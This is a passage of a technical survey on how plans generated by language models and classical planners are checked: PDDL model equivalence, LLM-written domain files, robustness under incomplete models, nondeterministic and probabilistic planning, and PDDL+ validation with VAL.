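Correct files can look different, so the researchers had to compare meanings to decide whether a file matched. Suppose a puzzle has only two blocks, a and b. One file's goal is "a on b". Another's is "a on b, b on the table, nothing on a, hand empty". The goals are equivalent, because once a is on b the other facts have to be true. The researchers' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal does, and then tests whether the two graphs are identical apart from the objects' names. The researchers wrote the rules for adding facts by hand for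 each of the three puzzles, so the program works only on those puzzles.

The 24.8% figure makes GPT-4o's understanding of the tasks look worse than it was. Many errors occurred because language models assigned types, such as "block", to objects when the supplied domain file had none. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these errors. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the more lasting result is that a file can be solvable and still misrepresent the task.

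Planetarium took the domain file as given. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues tested language models on the harder task of writing the actions. They built 24 new domains by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them, and compared each generated domain file with their own reference file by checking plans from one against the other. On the 16 easier domains, they counted the two files as equivalent only if every sampled plan from each was valid in the other. Most of the nine models tested could write domain files that produced plans, but the best, GPT-5-mini, wrote equivalent files for only 5 of the 16 domains.

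On the eight hardest domains, the most common disagreement was that the reference model's plan worked in the generated model, but the generated model's plan failed in the reference model. The generated model is too permissive in these cases, usually because it lacks a precondition. A validator that uses the generated model cannot catch this mistake, because a missing precondition only makes it easier for plans to pass.

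Language models were also worse at spotting missing conditions than extra ones. Tantakoun and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about faulty actions, without giving examples first. Average accuracy was 83.0% when a condition or effect had been added and 70.5% when one had been removed. Asking a language model to proofread the domain file is therefore least reliable for catching the kind of error that VAL also misses.

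### PDDLCoder

More recent systems let the language model revise its files repeatedly. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes both the domain file and the problem file from plain descriptions. The language model chooses when to edit a file, check its syntax, run a planner or get comments on the plan. The comments come from a second language model prompt that includes the original description and the plan but not the PDDL. This is sensible because a reviewer that reads the PDDL might accept its mistakes as rules of the task.

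In one test domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. In a run that the researchers print in full, the language model's first domain file let the arm pick any ring from a peg. The planner had the arm place the yellow ring on the yellow peg, on top of the green ring, and then pick the green ring out from underneath. This plan was valid in the generated model. When the reviewer objected that the arm could reach only the top ring, the language model added a rule that each peg holds at most one ring.

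The new plan worked, but the repaired model is stricter than the task. If every peg held a ring and two rings had to swap places, the model would have no solution, although a real arm could briefly rest one of them on top of a third ring. The repair was good enough for this problem, which had five pegs and four rings, but reusing the domain file for other problems without checking it would be a mistake.

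Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains. To score a plan, they ran it in a program built from a reference PDDL model that the system had no access to. The table compares the system with their adaptations of two earlier systems. All three used the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| System | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the reference model | Plan succeeded |
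|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems. The column of failed plans is the most relevant here, because a planner produced each of those plans and each was valid in the generated model. They make up 9% of the plans found with PDDLCoder and 28% of those found with NL2Plan. Without the reviewer's comments, PDDLCoder's successes fell from 95 to 73, and its success rate on the ring problems fell from 93% to 40%.

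Writing a formal model did not always make the plans better. When the researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Flash to reason step by step and write the plan itself, it solved 74.5% of the problems, far more than either earlier system. Its plans failed on problems with more than 100 objects, where PDDLCoder could still succeed. Results also depended heavily on the language model. PDDLCoder solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b but none with Llama 4 Scout, mostly because the model could not produce valid PDDL. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance.

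### LAPI(S)2 and the 73% figure

*LAPI(S)2*, by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, describes a second system from 2026 and compares how often plans pass VAL with how often they run elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote domain and problem files for seven standard planning domains, with 20 problems in each. The system checks the files for unreachable actions, preconditions that nothing can make true and goals that no action supports, then uses errors from the planner and VAL to revise the files. The prompts forbid changes to the starting facts, because the language model might otherwise remove an error by making the starting situation easier.

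VAL accepted plans for all 140 problems. When the researchers ran the plans in a simulator built on the original domain files, 73% were executable. The rate was 90% in Blocksworld, Barman and Grippers, 85% in Termes, 75% in Floortile, 45% in Tyreworld and 35% in Storage. So 38 of the 140 plans failed, 24 of them in Storage and Tyreworld. The average would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a new domain.

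The 100% figure mainly shows that the revised files always had a solution. A planner built each plan from the generated files, and VAL then checked the plan against those same files, so every plan would pass unless the planner had a bug.

Musumeci and colleagues call the 73% a "real-world execution success rate", but the simulator runs another PDDL model. The experiment measured how far one symbolic description differs from another, and both could be wrong about an actual storage depot. The system also received error messages from the simulator while revising its files, so the same reference model helped correct the plans and then scored them. A robot in a new kitchen has no such reference model. PDDLCoder's test was stricter on this point because its reference model gave no feedback.

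Most surprisingly, every rival method scored 0% in the simulator, including strong language models that wrote plans directly and LLM+P, which Musumeci and colleagues had given the original domain files. It is hard to believe that none of their plans was right, even for moving balls between rooms.

Mismatched names may partly explain the rivals' 0% scores. If a plan includes "grab block1" and the reference model has only "pick-up b1", the simulator rejects the first step, even if a person would recognise the two as the same action. LAPI(S)2 uses a language model to translate names before running the plans, but Musumeci and colleagues do not state whether they also translated the rivals' plans. Laule and colleagues translated every system's plans, and NL2Plan, one of those rivals, solved 45.3% of the problems. They used different problems and a different language model, so this does not prove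 that names caused the 0% scores, but it suggests that the scores reflect a flaw in the comparison more than the quality of the plans.

Translation can also hide errors, because the translator may repair a wrong plan, for instance by choosing a more sensible object than the plan named. Laule and colleagues tested their translator on plans made from the reference files, and 98.1% of these still worked afterwards, so it rarely spoils a correct plan. The test did not measure how often it repairs a wrong one.

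### Plans that survive a doubtful model

These experiments had a reference model to compare with. Most real settings have none, but the modeller may know which parts of the model are doubtful. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) proposed letting the modeller mark conditions that an action might require and effects that it might have, and give each a probability. The default probability is one half.

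Each doubtful feature is either real or not. With K of them there are 2ᴷ completed models, D₁, D₂ and so on. The method treats the features as independent, so the probability of a completed model, Pr(Dᵢ), is a product with one factor per feature: w if the feature is real in that model and 1 − w if it is not, where w is the modeller's probability for the feature. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completed models in which it reaches the goal G:

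R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every i for which γ(π, s₀, Dᵢ) satisfies G

Here γ(π, s₀, Dᵢ) is the state in which the plan ends if it starts from s₀ and the world works as Dᵢ describes.

Suppose the modeller has three doubts about the cup plan, each with probability one half:

- **Key:** opening the cupboard may require a key, and the robot has none.
- **Shelf:** taking the cup may require it to be on a low shelf, and it is on a high one.
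- **Light:** opening the cupboard may also switch on a light inside.

A need for a key or a low shelf would break the plan. The light makes no difference to it.

| Key needed | Low shelf needed | Light comes on | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fails |
| yes | yes | no | fails |
| yes | no | yes | fails |
| yes | no | no | fails |
| no | yes | yes | fails |
| no | yes | no | fails |
| no | no | yes | succeeds |
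| no | no | no | succeeds |

Each row has probability 1/8, so the plan's robustness is 2/8, or 25%. If the modeller lowered the probability of the key to 0.1, robustness would rise to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. An ordinary PDDL file cannot represent this uncertainty about the model.

The robot cannot improve its chances by repeating an action, because the doubtful features are unknown but fixed. If the door needs a key, it needs one on every attempt. A better strategy is to add actions that can succeed if the first ones fail, although this makes the plan longer. In one of the researchers' test domains, there is a 0.7 probability that all robots from a given manufacturer are unable to load heavy containers. Trying robots from k different manufacturers raises the chance of loading a container to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% with one manufacturer and about 66% with three.

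This strategy works only if the plan can continue after a failed action, so Nguyen and colleagues changed the rule for running a plan. Under their rule, an action with an unmet precondition leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues, whereas VAL would reject the plan at that step. In their own small example, the first action may fail, but the second may reach the goal by itself. That plan succeeds in 6 of 8 completed models under their rule, and in 4 of 8 if any failed action ends the plan. For the cup plan, both rules give 2 of 8 because the later actions depend on the earlier ones.

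Their rule suits attempts that fail harmlessly. It is too generous when failure has consequences, such as a broken handle or a dropped container, because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing.

The table of completed models doubles with each new doubt. Twenty doubts give about a million rows, and forty about a trillion. Nguyen and colleagues later proved that computing robustness is #P-complete, even when all completed models are equally likely. #P is a class of problems of counting solutions, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in it. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Robustness may still be easy to compute for a particular plan, as with the cup, where one multiplication replaces the whole table.

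For harder cases, *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) replaces the exact value with upper and lower bounds, which are enough to guide a search for better plans. Its planner, PISA, beat an existing planner for incomplete models in most of the domains tested. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) extends it to learn from records of past successful plans, which also leaves the modeller fewer doubts to settle.

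The 25% robustness figure depends on how complete the list of doubts is. The definition assumes that one of the completed models is true, so an obstacle that nobody has marked or has a word for is treated as impossible. The probabilities are the modeller's guesses, and treating them as independent can distort the result. In a home with a small child, locked cupboards and high shelves may go together. If the key and the low shelf were always needed together or not at all, the cup plan's robustness would be 50% instead of 25%. Nguyen and colleagues left out such connections because modellers would have to supply much more information. Even so, a rough estimate tied to specific doubts is more useful to the robot's owner than a pass with no estimate.

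### LLM-Modulo and the source of the critics' models

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed LLM-Modulo as a general way to get reliable plans from unreliable language models. The language model generates a plan, and separate programs called critics check it. Hard critics, which can include VAL, test correctness, for example whether preconditions hold and whether there is enough time or money. Soft critics evaluate style and preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model generates another plan. The system returns a plan only when it passes every hard critic.

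With VAL as the critic, this loop raised the success rate to 82% on block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and to 70% on a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% on a version of the block problems with misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that even on that version, any plan the system returns has passed VAL and is "guaranteed correct by its model".

The paper also argues that language models cannot plan by themselves. That claim is harder to defend now that DeepSeek v4 Flash has solved 74.5% of Laule and colleagues' problems without a planner. The case for outside critics does not depend on it, since a model that solves about three in four problems still needs its plans checked.

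A stronger objection is that the guarantee depends on the critic's model, which may be wrong. If the model wrongly allows the robot to hold a cup, a plate and a bowl in one gripper, the loop will accept a plan that does so. If another rule in the model is mistaken, the loop may also reject a workable plan and steer the language model towards the unworkable one. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that the framework's soundness is "inherited" from the hard critics.

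Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model suggest the actions, preconditions and effects for a domain, and that human experts correct and approve the result. The experts do this once per domain, and the critics can then check any number of plans without them. Users help complete the description of each new problem. Some critics can be simulators instead of symbolic models, although the researchers point out that somebody has to write the simulator too.

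This division of labour is reasonable because carefully reviewing one domain model takes far less work than reviewing every plan. Human review matters more when a language model has drafted the domain model. If the same language model also proposes the plans, a single misconception can appear in both, and the critic will not detect it. But reviewers have to look for missing conditions, which language models find especially hard to spot. Fox and colleagues had also found that most errors were in domain models, long before language models wrote any.

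Kambhampati and colleagues are more modest when they compare their framework to the planning of NASA missions, where they write that critics can at best give a plan a "no objection" certificate, each from its own point of view. That describes the value of a hard critic well. It also suggests that reviewing a model once per domain is enough when the domain is stable, as a delivery company's rules for loading trucks may be for years. A family kitchen can change the day after the expert approves the model.

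## Uncertain outcomes and hidden facts

Even a correct model may not determine how a plan will turn out. The modeller may know that the gripper sometimes misses, or that the owner keeps the cup in one of two cupboards, without knowing whether the gripper will miss this time or which cupboard holds the cup. Classical planning cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that the controller knows the whole state (A1) and that every action has one result (A2). Without those assumptions, a fixed list of actions is often not enough, and a checker must check many possible runs instead of one.

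### Belief states

Suppose the cup is in either the left or the right cupboard, and both are closed. A planner can represent this with a belief state, the set of situations that the robot considers possible:

{cup in left cupboard, cup in right cupboard}

An action changes every situation in the set. If the robot opens the left cupboard, both situations remain possible, and the left door is open in each. An action's preconditions must also hold in every situation, because the robot doesn't know which one is real. "Take the cup from the left cupboard" would fail the check, since the cup is in the right cupboard in one of them. An observation removes the situations that conflict with it. If the robot looks into the left cupboard and the cup isn't there, only the situation with the cup in the right cupboard remains.

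A belief state can also give each situation a probability. Say the cup is in the left cupboard with probability 0.7, and the camera misses a cup one time in ten. If the robot looks there and detects nothing, the probability that the cup is in the left cupboard anyway is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.19

The robot should try the right cupboard next, but it shouldn't rule out the left one.

### Plans that cover every case

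Sometimes one sequence of actions works whatever the hidden facts are. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) calls the search for such a sequence conformant planning. For example, if the robot can move everything in an open cupboard onto the table, it can open and empty the left cupboard, then do the same with the right one. The cup ends up on the table whichever cupboard it was in, along with all the other dishes.

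A contingent plan handles hidden facts by branching on what the robot observes. For example, a robot that knows a cup is in one of two cupboards opens the left one and looks inside. If the cup is there, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it opens the right cupboard and takes the cup from there.

Actions with several possible results also require branches. The transition function γ(s, a) now gives a set of next states, and the plan needs an instruction for each. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies such plans by how strongly they guarantee success. The table lists these three classes alongside the other kinds of plan.

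| Kind of plan | What it promises | What a checker has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Conformant | It reaches the goal without any observations. | The same sequence works from every possible start and for every combination of results. |
| Contingent | It reaches the goal by branching on observations. | Every branch works, and each choice of branch depends only on facts the robot can observe. |
| Weak | It has some chance of reaching the goal. | At least one run reaches the goal. |
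| Strong | It always reaches the goal. | Every run reaches the goal, and none gets stuck or goes round in circles. |
| Strong cyclic | It reaches the goal if retries eventually succeed. | From every state that a run can reach, the plan still has a way to the goal. |
| Policy with a required success probability | It reaches the goal with, say, 90% probability. | The probabilities of the successful runs add up to at least 90%. |

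The classes overlap. The contingent plan for the two cupboards is also a strong plan if opening, looking and taking always work.

VAL's verdict on the original cup plan is weaker than it first appeared because the action model listed only the intended result of each action. If the modeller adds the possibility that the cup slips, the same three actions form a weak plan, which works as long as nothing goes wrong.

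### Retries and the fairness assumption

Suppose the gripper sometimes misses the cup and leaves it where it was. No plan that relies on this gripper can be strong, because the gripper might miss every time. The plan "keep trying until you are holding the cup" is strong cyclic, since another attempt is always possible. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives the example of throwing a die until it shows a six. The probability of eventually getting a six is 1, although there is no upper limit on the number of throws.

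Planners can build both kinds of plan by working backwards from the goal. A strong planner repeatedly adds states in which some action is certain to lead to a state it has already covered. A strong cyclic planner does the same, but when it finds no more such states, it also accepts those in which an action might lead to a covered state. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) points out that the resulting plan guarantees progress only in the states where the planner found an action certain to lead to a covered state. In the others, the robot may keep returning to the same states.

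A strong cyclic plan therefore relies on an assumption of fairness. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), which covers fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, describes fairness as meaning that no possible result "can be skipped forever". The paper contrasts this assumption with the one behind strong planning, which prepares for results that an adversary might have chosen.

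A strong cyclic plan can still fail if the model leaves out the child lock. Suppose the cupboard doors in this house tend to stick, so the modeller gives "open" two possible results: the door opens, or it stays closed. The plan is to pull until the door opens, then take the cup and put it on the table. It passes as strong cyclic because a checker finds a way to the goal from every state the plan can reach in the model. But this door is locked, so pulling never opens it, and the robot pulls until its battery runs out.

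The modeller has treated a fixed obstacle as a chance failure that might not recur on the next attempt. If the model includes the lock as a hidden fact, the belief state contains one state in which the door is locked and one in which it is unlocked. Repeated pulling cannot reach the goal if the door is locked, so the same plan now fails the check.

Repeated failures are also evidence that a door is locked. Suppose 5% of cupboards are locked, and an unlocked door opens on half of all pulls. After five failed pulls, the probability that the door is locked is about 63%, and after ten it is about 98%. The plan cannot use this evidence, because the modelled state after the tenth pull is the same as before the first. A counter and a limit on attempts would solve the problem, provided the plan includes something else to try at the limit.

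Earlier planners had one fairness assumption built in, so a modeller could not combine different ones. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* proposes writing these assumptions into the planning problem instead. A modeller could then treat grasping as fair and opening as unfair, for example, and a reviewer could question either choice.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "fair": results occur with fixed probabilities, or they merely keep occurring. A gripper that works twice, jams twice, and repeats this pattern forever is fair only in the second sense. Success and failure both keep occurring, but the gripper never works three times in a row. If each attempt had an independent, fixed chance of success, three successes in a row would eventually happen with probability 1. The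 difference matters when the goal concerns a whole sequence of events.

### Plans with a required chance of success

Some actions can fail in ways that retrying cannot fix. Suppose each attempt to grasp the cup succeeds with probability 0.8, misses harmlessly with probability 0.15, and breaks the cup with probability 0.05. No strong or strong cyclic plan exists, because the goal cannot be reached once the cup is broken. The owner may still accept a plan that usually works.

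Such a plan takes the form of a policy π, a rule that gives an action for each state the robot may be in. Let V(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s. V is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. In every other state,

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The chance of success from a given state is the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that next state is. For a robot that keeps trying to grasp the cup, V = 0.8 + 0.15V, since a miss puts it back where it started. This gives V = 0.8/0.85, or about 94%, because the robot can retry after a miss but not after breaking the cup.

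Larger problems need one equation per reachable state, which probabilistic model checkers can set up and solve automatically. The 2004 planning competition was the first to include a track for uncertain actions. Its organisers thought exact evaluation would be too difficult, so they simulated up to 30 runs of each problem and averaged the results (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005, *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*). Their notation, PPDDL, extends PDDL with probabilistic effects.

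### How hard these problems are

Rintanen's 2004 paper completed a series of results on how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists. The earlier results came from Bylander, from Littman, from Haslum and Jonsson, and from Madani, Hanks and Condon.

| Does this kind of plan exist? | Complexity | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Classical plan | PSPACE-complete | Bylander, 1994 |
| Strong or strong cyclic plan, with everything observable | EXP-complete | Littman, 1997 |
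| Policy with a required success probability, with everything observable | EXP-complete | Littman, 1997 |
| Conformant plan | EXPSPACE-complete | Haslum and Jonsson, 2000 |
| Contingent plan, with some facts observable | 2-EXP-complete | Rintanen, 2004 |
| Plan without observations, with a required success probability below 1 | Undecidable | Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003 |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem description. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those solvable with exponential memory. For 2-EXP, the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. The "complete" problems in a class are its hardest. "Undecidable" means no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

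Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible belief states. A model with ten true-or-false facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A belief state is any set of these states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible belief states, a number with 309 digits. A plan may have to pass through a great many of them, so it can become extremely long.

Finding a blind plan with a 90% chance of success is harder than finding one that is certain to work. Rintanen explains that for certainty, a planner only has to track which situations are possible, and there are finitely many sets of situations. For a 90% chance, it must also track the exact probabilities, which can be distributed in infinitely many ways. A longer plan may always raise the chance a little, so there is no general point at which the planner can stop searching.

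All these results describe how hard it is to find a plan in the worst case. Checking a given plan can be much easier, but following it through every case still becomes slow. Twenty unknown true-or-false facts give about a million possible starting states. If the plan also contains ten actions with two possible results each, every starting state leads to as many as 1,024 runs, or about a billion in total.

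Instead of listing every case, checkers can use formulas that describe many states at once. The formula "the left cupboard is open" covers every state in which that is true, wherever the cup is. Cimatti and colleagues used this technique, called symbolic model checking, in their planner MBP. Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues extended it to problems with hidden facts in *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (2006), often outperforming other planners by orders of magnitude. Their algorithm always terminates and finds a strong plan if one exists, but in the worst case it takes too long to be usable. Exhaustive checking is practical for small models and for larger ones with a convenient structure.

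### How small errors add up

Individual actions can be quite reliable while the plan as a whole is not. If a plan has twenty steps, each step works 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them work is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

One retry per step makes a large difference. If the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The chance that the whole plan works is then

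0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the robot notices each failure and that the failure does no damage. It also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often unrealistic. If a drawer is locked or the camera is misaligned, the retry will probably fail for the same reason.

If half the failures are like this, 2.5% of steps can never succeed and the other failures are due to chance. One retry per step then raises the plan's chance of success from 36% to only about 59%. If all the failures have permanent causes, retrying does not help.

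Failures of different steps can also depend on each other. If bad lighting ruins all twenty steps of a plan in 5% of kitchens and every step works in the rest, each step has a 95% success rate, and so does the whole plan. If instead exactly one step fails on every run, and each of the twenty is equally likely to fail, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but the plan never works. It is therefore hard to predict how often a long plan will succeed from the success rate of each action without also knowing why the actions fail.

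### Replanning when something unexpected happens

Preparing for every case is expensive, and many surprises are minor. If the cup slips back onto the shelf, the robot can plan again from there. FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe, works this way:

1. Replace each uncertain action with ordinary actions that have a single result.
2. Find a plan for the simplified problem with FF, a fast classical planner.
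3. Carry out the plan until the observed state differs from the expected one.
4. Plan again from the observed state.

FF-Replan won the 2004 competition against planners that reasoned about the probabilities. That version kept only the most likely result of each action. A later version creates a separate action for every possible result, which in effect lets the planner choose each action's result. It wasn't an official entry in 2006, but it did better than the winner when Yoon and colleagues ran it on that year's problems. They were surprised by this success and called the method a strawman.

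The choice of problems partly explains FF-Replan's 2004 win. Fourteen of the twenty problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where the worst possible outcome was a block slipping onto the table or a truck going to the wrong city. Younes and colleagues report that FF-Replan's lead came mainly from these problems and that it did much worse on the other six.

One of the six was an air travel problem in which each attempt to finish boarding succeeds with probability 1/20 and otherwise changes nothing. The winning version of FF-Replan kept only the most likely result, which was no change, so it had no action that could complete boarding and failed every time. The later version succeeded on every run.

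The organisers designed some of the problems to defeat replanning. In one, a car has a 15% chance of a flat tyre on each move and can carry one spare. The shortest route takes nine moves and succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. A longer route that collects spare tyres along the way succeeds just over 57% of the time. If a planner ignores flat tyres, collecting spares doesn't improve its plan, and by the time it replans, the car is already stranded.

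Little and Thiébaux generalised the point in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007). They gave conditions under which a problem is "probabilistically interesting", so that a planner which simplifies away the probabilities loses essential information. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post, summarises the conditions:

- There is more than one path to the goal.
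- The planner's choice of action affects which path it follows.
- There is a dead end that a better choice makes less likely, and both choices leave some chance of reaching the goal.

Stacking blocks is not interesting in this sense if a dropped block can always be picked up again. In a simple example of an interesting problem, a person is on a roof and the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, wait for someone to raise the ladder and climb down safely, or climb down without it and risk a fatal fall. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action and the safe plan takes two, so both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb without it. Each version's plan would pass VAL in that version's simplified model, but FF-Replan cannot replan after a fatal fall.

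A comment in the published file for this problem, *Climber* (Thiébaux and Little, 2008), describes the risk as "50-50", but the code gives the fall a probability of 0.4. A checker that reads only the code would calculate a 60% chance of survival, while a reader of the comment would expect 50%. The safe plan is better either way, but the mismatch could matter in a closer choice between two risky plans.

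The blog post also describes a simplification that keeps some of the information about probabilities. Each possible result becomes a separate action with a cost of −log p, where p is its probability, so a plan with a lower total cost is more likely. Climbing alone has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and the safe plan has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call for help. In other problems this method can choose badly, because it compares only single runs in which every action has the desired result. It may rank a plan whose failures are harmless below one that is slightly more likely to work on the first attempt but fatal if it fails.

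The objection is correct, but replanning can still be a good choice when a problem has dead ends. In the 2006 problems, FF-Replan did best in three of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues think this was mainly because it could handle larger problems than its competitors, and they found that one domain was much easier than in 2004. For a household robot, a sensible compromise is to replan after harmless surprises and look ahead before actions that could break something or hurt someone.

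### Planning while objects are still missing

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household robots that combines a symbolic check with probabilities for hidden facts. The system represents the house as a graph of rooms, objects and their relations. A language model writes the plans, and the system simulates each one on the graph to check that every action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches the goal. It also requires the robot to close any container it opens and switch off appliances that could be dangerous, so it would have flagged the open cupboard door in the original cup plan.

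Many errors have an obvious correction. If the robot tries to grasp a cup that is too far away, the system adds a step to go to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, the system adds steps to go to the cupboard and open it. The system prompts the language model for a new plan only when the graph does not determine a repair.

When an object's location is unknown, the system keeps a probability for each room and estimates how far the robot will travel to find the object. Suppose the cup is in the kitchen with probability 0.6 and in the dining room with probability 0.4. If finding it in the kitchen takes 4 metres of travel, and searching the kitchen first and then finding it in the dining room takes 14, the expected distance is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8 metres. A system that considered only the likelier room would expect 4 metres. In tests on houses it had not seen in training, the component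 that predicts locations ranked the correct room first only 47% of the time, so the estimate needs to include the other rooms.

When an instruction contains several tasks, the system compares all possible orders, picks the most efficient one that passes the check, and starts with its first task. After each task, it updates the probabilities with what the robot has seen and chooses again. For example, the robot may see the cup while searching for a plate, which could make fetching the cup the best next task.

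Wang and colleagues tested the system on 500 simulated instructions with two to five tasks each. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model small enough to run locally.

| Method | Success (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 19.9 | 86.69 |
| Language model with error messages from the graph | 75.6 | 83.01 |
| Plans built from the graph alone | 60.2 | 84.51 |
| GAVEL, likeliest room only, fixed order | 92.6 | 82.45 |
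| GAVEL, all rooms, fixed order | 92.6 | 79.69 |
| GAVEL, all rooms, order updated after each task | 92.6 | 78.01 |
| Known locations and correct plans | 100.0 | 56.17 |

The gain in success came from checking and repairing the plans. Keeping all the rooms and updating the order did not affect success, but together they shortened the journey by about 5.4%, a modest saving compared with how much less the robot travelled when it knew where everything was. The plans built from the graph alone failed on exactly the instructions that required an appliance, such as washing a plate, because the method could not infer that the robot had to run the dishwasher.

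Stronger language models also benefited. On 100 of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.6% to 99.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. The models had to write the whole plan in one attempt without feedback, so the low initial scores don't mean they would fail as often in ordinary use. The comparison suggests that even strong models leave out routine steps that a simple symbolic check can restore.

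GAVEL handles hidden locations but not uncertain results. Each of its nine actions has a single modelled result, so its plans don't account for a cup slipping or breaking. It also rules out a room if the robot searches it without seeing the object, although a camera can miss things. The simulator applies symbolic rules for the same nine actions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph does not test whether the robot can physically reach an object or move without a collision. Of the 38 failures they analysed in the test with several tasks, 21 came from identifying the wrong objects in the instruction, and only five came from plans that the robot could not execute.

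## Timing, outside events and small disturbances

In the original cup plan, every action happens instantly and nothing in the kitchen changes unless the robot changes it. Neither assumption holds when the robot fills the sink. The water keeps rising after the robot has turned on the tap, and if the robot turns the tap off too late, the sink overflows even though the plan had the right actions in the right order.

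### Durative actions, processes and events

PDDL2.1 has durative actions, which take a stated amount of time. The modeller specifies which of an action's conditions must hold at its start, at its end, or throughout. A condition that must hold throughout is called an invariant. For example, "rinse the cup" might take 30 seconds and require an empty sink at the start, with running water as an invariant.

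Under PDDL2.1, however, nothing can change continuously except as part of one of the agent's own actions. Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, describe PDDL+, a language they first set out in a 2002 report, which removes this restriction. It adds processes, which change a number continuously while their conditions hold, and events, which change the state at the instant their conditions become true. For the sink, a modeller might write:

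```
(:process filling
  :parameters (?s - sink)
  :precondition (tap-on ?s)
  :effect (increase (litres ?s) (* #t (inflow ?s))))

(:event overflow
  :parameters (?s - sink)
  :precondition (and (not (floor-wet))
                     (>= (litres ?s) (capacity ?s)))
  :effect (floor-wet))
```

The symbol `#t` marks a change that depends on elapsed time, so the sink gains water at the rate "inflow". The robot's actions only turn the tap on and off. Other processes and events need no action from the agent. In Fox and Long's model of a planetary lander, day begins on its own, and the battery drains whenever demand for power exceeds supply.

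A modeller could divide the filling into a few fixed steps instead, but a coarse model can be expensive. Fox and Long cite Boddy and Johnson, who planned oil refinery operations and estimated that a 1% loss of efficiency from such approximations could cost a fairly large refinery $250,000 a day.

### How VAL checks a plan with events

A PDDL+ plan lists only the agent's actions, so the flood doesn't appear in it. Suppose the sink holds 20 litres, the tap supplies 0.2 litres per second, and the goal is at least 15 litres in the sink and a dry floor. The plan turns the tap on at 0 seconds and off at 110. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, extended VAL to find the events that such a plan triggers. Between the two actions, it works like this:

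1. Calculate when each event's conditions will first become true. The water level is 0.2*t* litres after *t* seconds, so the overflow happens at 100 seconds.
2. Check that all invariants hold up to that moment, and update the numbers. The sink now contains 20 litres.
3. Apply the event. The floor is now wet.
4. Search again from 100 seconds to the next action, because the event may have changed what happens next. Here it triggers nothing else.
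5. Apply the next action, turning off the tap at 110 seconds.

The plan fails because the floor is wet. If the robot turns the tap off at 80 seconds, the sink contains 16 litres, no event occurs, and the plan passes. Howey and colleagues give a similar example in which a tank must be nearly emptied without running dry. Starting to reduce the flow at time 86 was too late, and starting slightly earlier fixed the plan.

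The plan validator VAL treats an event as exogenous if the agent does not carry it out, even when the agent's own action set it off. To check for these events exhaustively, VAL would have to consider every combination of objects that could take part in one. If a lit match can blow up a kitchen with a gas leak, five kitchens and 362 matches give 1,810 possible explosions. VAL instead considers only events connected to something that has just changed, so when somebody lights one match, it checks only five explosions.

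An event happens when its conditions become true, and it can happen again only after they have been false. Without this rule, one overflow would repeat at every instant. But the rule also means that no event can happen in the starting state. If the problem file describes a sink that is already full with the tap running, VAL will not trigger the overflow, and a modeller who doesn't know this may accept a plan that should fail.

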